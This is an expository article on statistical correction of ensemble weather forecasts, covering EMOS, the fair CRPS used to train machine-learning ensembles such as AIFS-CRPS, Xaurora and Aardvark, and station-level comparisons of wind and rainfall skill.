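Hemri, Scheuerer and colleagues (2015) found in *Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts* that the gap in skill between the raw and corrected forecasts stayed "almost constant", especially for wind. They had expected correction to help less as the model improved. They used the temperature, rain and wind forecasts from ECMWF's trial of EMOS on data from January 2002 to March 2014.

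Richardson reports that, at the European stations, correction reduced the CRPS of temperature forecasts by about the same percentage in 2014 as in 2004, both five and ten days ahead. For wind speed, the median reduction stayed at around 10–15%, but the largest reductions shrank from as much as 60% in 2008–2010 to about 35%, so upgrades may have removed some of the worst local errors.

The raw and corrected forecasts improved at a similar rate over these years. Hemri and colleagues explain that model upgrades raise the forecasts' potential skill, which is the skill they would have without systematic errors, while correction removes those errors.

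Suppose an ensemble forecasts a region's average temperature with a typical error of 2 degrees, and its spread matches that error. One station in the region averages 1 degree colder than the forecast, and its difference from the regional average also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The ensemble represents neither of these local effects. An upgrade then reduces the regional error and the spread to 1.5 degrees and changes nothing else. With normal distributions, the average CRPS at the station is as follows.

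| | Raw | Corrected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 1.55 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| After the upgrade | 1.38 | 1.20 | 0.18 |

Both forecasts improve, and the gap widens a little because local effects now make up more of the total error. Real upgrades, such as a finer grid, also remove some local error, which may be why the actual gap hardly changed.

Statistical correction improved a good model's forecasts about as much as a poor model's, so a centre could benefit from both improving its model and correcting the output.

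### Training a model with the CRPS

Most of the first machine-learning weather models produced single forecasts. Their developers trained neural networks on ERA5, ECMWF's gridded reconstruction of past weather, to minimize the mean squared error. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) explains that minimizing that error encourages blurred forecasts.

Suppose a gale will hit one of two towns, with equal probability, bringing wind of 20 metres per second to that town and none to the other. A forecast of 10 for both towns has a squared error of 100 in each. A forecast of 20 for one town and zero for the other has no error half the time and a squared error of 400 in each town the other half, an average of 200. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore favours the forecast of 10, although neither town will have that wind. Ensembles built from models trained this way tend to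 have too little spread.

ECMWF instead trained its machine-learning ensemble, AIFS-CRPS, on a form of the CRPS, and has run it operationally alongside the physical ensemble since July 1, 2025. The network takes in random numbers as well as the state of the atmosphere, so different random numbers give different members. In training, the network produces a small ensemble from one starting state, and its parameters are adjusted to lower the ensemble's CRPS against the analysis. Training sets 229 million parameters this way, whereas EMOS uses the same score to set four coefficients. Statistics is therefore used to build the forecast model as well as to correct its output.

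The ordinary CRPS doesn't work well for this because the training ensembles are so small. To save computing, the version with a 30 km grid used only two members. The score treats those two members as the whole forecast distribution, which favours too little spread. Lang and colleagues therefore started from the "fair" CRPS:

$$fCRPS = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i |x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|$$

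The fair CRPS differs from the ordinary CRPS only in using M(M − 1) instead of M² in the second term, which gives more credit for spread. If the members and the real weather are normally distributed around the same mean, the ordinary CRPS gives two members the best expected score when their spread is only 38% of the correct value. The fair CRPS gives them the best expected score when their spread is correct. In the gale example, two members that each pick a town at random have an expected fair CRPS of 5, while two identical forecasts of 10 score 10.

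If one of two members matches the analysis exactly, the two terms of the fair CRPS cancel and the other member can take any value without penalty. ECMWF therefore used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. With two members, the spread that scores best under this mixture is only about 5% below the correct value.

ECMWF trained the network on weather from 1979 to 2017, then adjusted it using the centre's operational analyses from 2016 to 2023. The network still depends on the physical system, because its members start from the same perturbed states as the physical ensemble. Lang and colleagues report that it outperformed the physical ensemble for most variables and forecast ranges up to two weeks. It was also better several weeks ahead, but the two were about equal once the evaluation removed the effect of each model's biases. Statistical correction could therefore have given the physical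 ensemble much of the network's advantage at that longer range.

### Calibrated on the grid, overconfident at stations

Training on a proper score encourages calibration but does not guarantee it. The result also depends on the data the model is trained to match. AIFS-CRPS learns from gridded analyses, so even perfect training would calibrate it for grid boxes, not for the weather stations inside them.

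In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) started with Aardvark Weather, a network that forecasts directly from satellite, balloon and surface observations, without a physical model. They added random changes in two parts of the network and retrained it with the fair CRPS, so that it produced an ensemble of 49 forecasts instead of one. They tested its forecasts from 2018 against both grids and stations, without any later correction.

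On the grid, the ratio of spread to error, averaged over six variables, was 1.03 on day one and 0.93 on day ten. The rank histograms were nearly flat. On day one, 3.1% to 5.5% of the values fell outside the ensemble's range, depending on the variable, close to the ideal 4%.

At weather stations, the histograms were mildly U-shaped, and 6–8% of temperatures fell in the outer bins. On day one, the wind speed was below every ensemble member in 6.6% of cases, rather than the expected 2%. The ratio of spread to error was 0.84–0.93 for temperature.

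Almeida and colleagues improved the station results by training separate versions of the system on station observations. Before that training, the ratio was only 0.69–0.81 for temperature and 0.32–0.41 for wind from day one to day ten. Training on station data reduced the CRPS by 2–10% for temperature and 19–29% for wind. Training on the grid or on stations improved only the forecasts for that target. Station training does much the same job as EMOS, so the system still applies a statistical correction, but does so inside the network.

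The system was well calibrated but less accurate than ECMWF's physical ensemble. On the grid, its CRPS was 71% higher on day one and 9–17% higher by day ten.

### Wind forecasts at 9,246 stations

Kocsis and Baran made the most direct comparison of physical and machine-learning ensembles with and without statistical correction. They used ECMWF's operational wind speed forecasts from July 1 to November 30, 2025, for 9,246 stations around the world. Both ensembles had 50 members and forecast up to 15 days ahead. The physical ensemble had a 9 km grid, and the machine-learning ensemble, AIFS-CRPS, had a 30 km grid. For each station, they used the forecast at the nearest grid point.

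They corrected both ensembles with EMOS and with quantile regression, refitting each method daily to data from the previous 60 days. They fitted EMOS separately for each station, but quantile regression has more quantities to estimate, so they fitted it for each of 100 groups of similar stations. They used the first 60 days only for training and tested the forecasts from September 13 to November 30.

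Before statistical correction, the physical ensemble had a better CRPS than the machine-learning ensemble, AIFS-CRPS, at every forecast range, but correction reduced the difference. The table compares the two ensembles and gives the share of stations where the difference was statistically significant in either direction.

| | Raw | EMOS | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, day 1 | 4.6% worse | 2.7% worse | 2.8% worse |
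| CRPS, day 10 | 3.7% worse | 0.1% better | equal |
| Stations with a significant difference, day 1 | 64% | 25% | 26% |
| Stations with a significant difference, day 10 | 53% | 16% | 19% |

Kocsis and Baran suggest that the physical ensemble's lead comes partly from its finer grid. Statistical correction can make up for some of a coarse grid's local errors, and by day ten of the forecast it had removed the whole difference. On day one, more than half of the difference remained after correction, so the physical ensemble contained better information about the next day's wind.

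The choice of ensemble mattered much less than whether it was corrected. Both raw ensembles had a worse average CRPS than a climatological forecast made from each station's 50 most recent observations. After correction, both were significantly better than that forecast up to day 11. The corrections used no information about the coming weather beyond the raw ensembles, so the ensembles must already have contained the useful information.

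Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. Both raw ensembles had strongly U-shaped rank histograms, and the observed wind was more often near the bottom of the ensemble than the top. About 96% of observations should fall within the ensemble's range. The physical ensemble came closer to this than AIFS-CRPS at every lead time, and the share rose for both at longer lead times as their members spread out.

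Correction made the coverage of the two systems almost identical. Quantile regression gave better coverage than EMOS, although EMOS had the better CRPS for the first week. Neither method removed all the underdispersion. At long range, the corrected forecasts were both sharper and better calibrated than the raw ones. Beyond day ten, the raw physical ensemble's intervals were wider on average than the climatological ones.

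Measured against the gridded ERA5 data, the physical ensemble had too much spread on day one in 2018. Almeida and colleagues give its ratio of spread to error as 1.24, averaged over six variables. This differs greatly from the station results, although those cover different years and variables.

Kocsis and Baran's comparison covers one variable and only 79 days. About four-fifths of the stations were north of the tropics, where the physical ensemble did best at short range after correction. In the tropics, at every range, corrected AIFS-CRPS was significantly better at more stations than the corrected physical ensemble was.

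The ranking of the raw forecasts is also uncertain. Kocsis and Baran note that Lang and colleagues compared the two systems at stations from February to September 2024 and found AIFS-CRPS significantly better for wind in the tropics and farther north. The two studies covered different periods and stations. ECMWF also upgraded both systems on May 12, 2026, so the exact differences may no longer apply. The upgrades are unlikely to have removed the need for correction, since the physical ensemble still needed it after 11 years of development following the 2014 study.

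### Correction still helps on the grid

A machine-learning ensemble can need correction for reasons other than local effects at stations. *Xaurora* (Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, 2026) turned a small version of Aurora, a network that produces single forecasts, into an ensemble and trained it with the fair CRPS. The paper tested the ensemble's forecasts for 2022 against ERA5, which is gridded, and used no station data in the test.

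Xaurora generally had too little spread, especially in the first days. One likely reason is that all its members start from the same state, while Google DeepMind's GenCast starts each member from a slightly different one. By day 15, the ratio of spread to error was close to 1 for Xaurora, GenCast and ECMWF's physical ensemble.

Walt and colleagues corrected the spread by moving each member away from the ensemble mean. In its simplest form, with a factor g, the correction is

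$$x_i' = \bar{x} + g\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

If three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees and g is 1.5, the corrected values are 17, 20 and 23. The actual method splits the differences between members into patterns of different sizes, from those spanning the globe to those near the smallest the grid can resolve. The factor depends on the pattern's size and how far ahead the forecast is. Large patterns generally needed the most extra spread. Walt and colleagues estimated the factors from forecasts for 2021 and applied them to 2022.

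The correction made the rank histograms much flatter and improved the CRPS by up to 15%. It left the ensemble mean unchanged, so the whole gain came from better spread. However, the factors were the same everywhere and on every day. The ensemble stayed overconfident where its members agreed closely, because multiplying a small difference by 1.5 still gives a small difference. EMOS avoids this because its variance includes a constant.

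Correction can also change which model looks best. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, compared African rainfall forecasts from ECMWF's physical ensemble and three machine-learning models. They argue that a fair comparison should use corrected forecasts, because those are what a forecaster would ideally use. They corrected every model with the same method, which assumes only that a higher rain forecast never means a lower chance of heavy rain. They checked the results against three gridded rainfall datasets that combine satellite and rain-gauge measurements.

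The machine-learning models were typically about 5% better than the physical ensemble, except in dry, high areas, where the physical ensemble did better. After correction, GraphCast's single forecasts were about as skilful overall as those from FGN, an ensemble trained on the fair CRPS, though FGN was still significantly better at longer ranges. The correction supplied the uncertainty estimates that GraphCast lacked, much as MOS did for the single forecasts of the 1970s.
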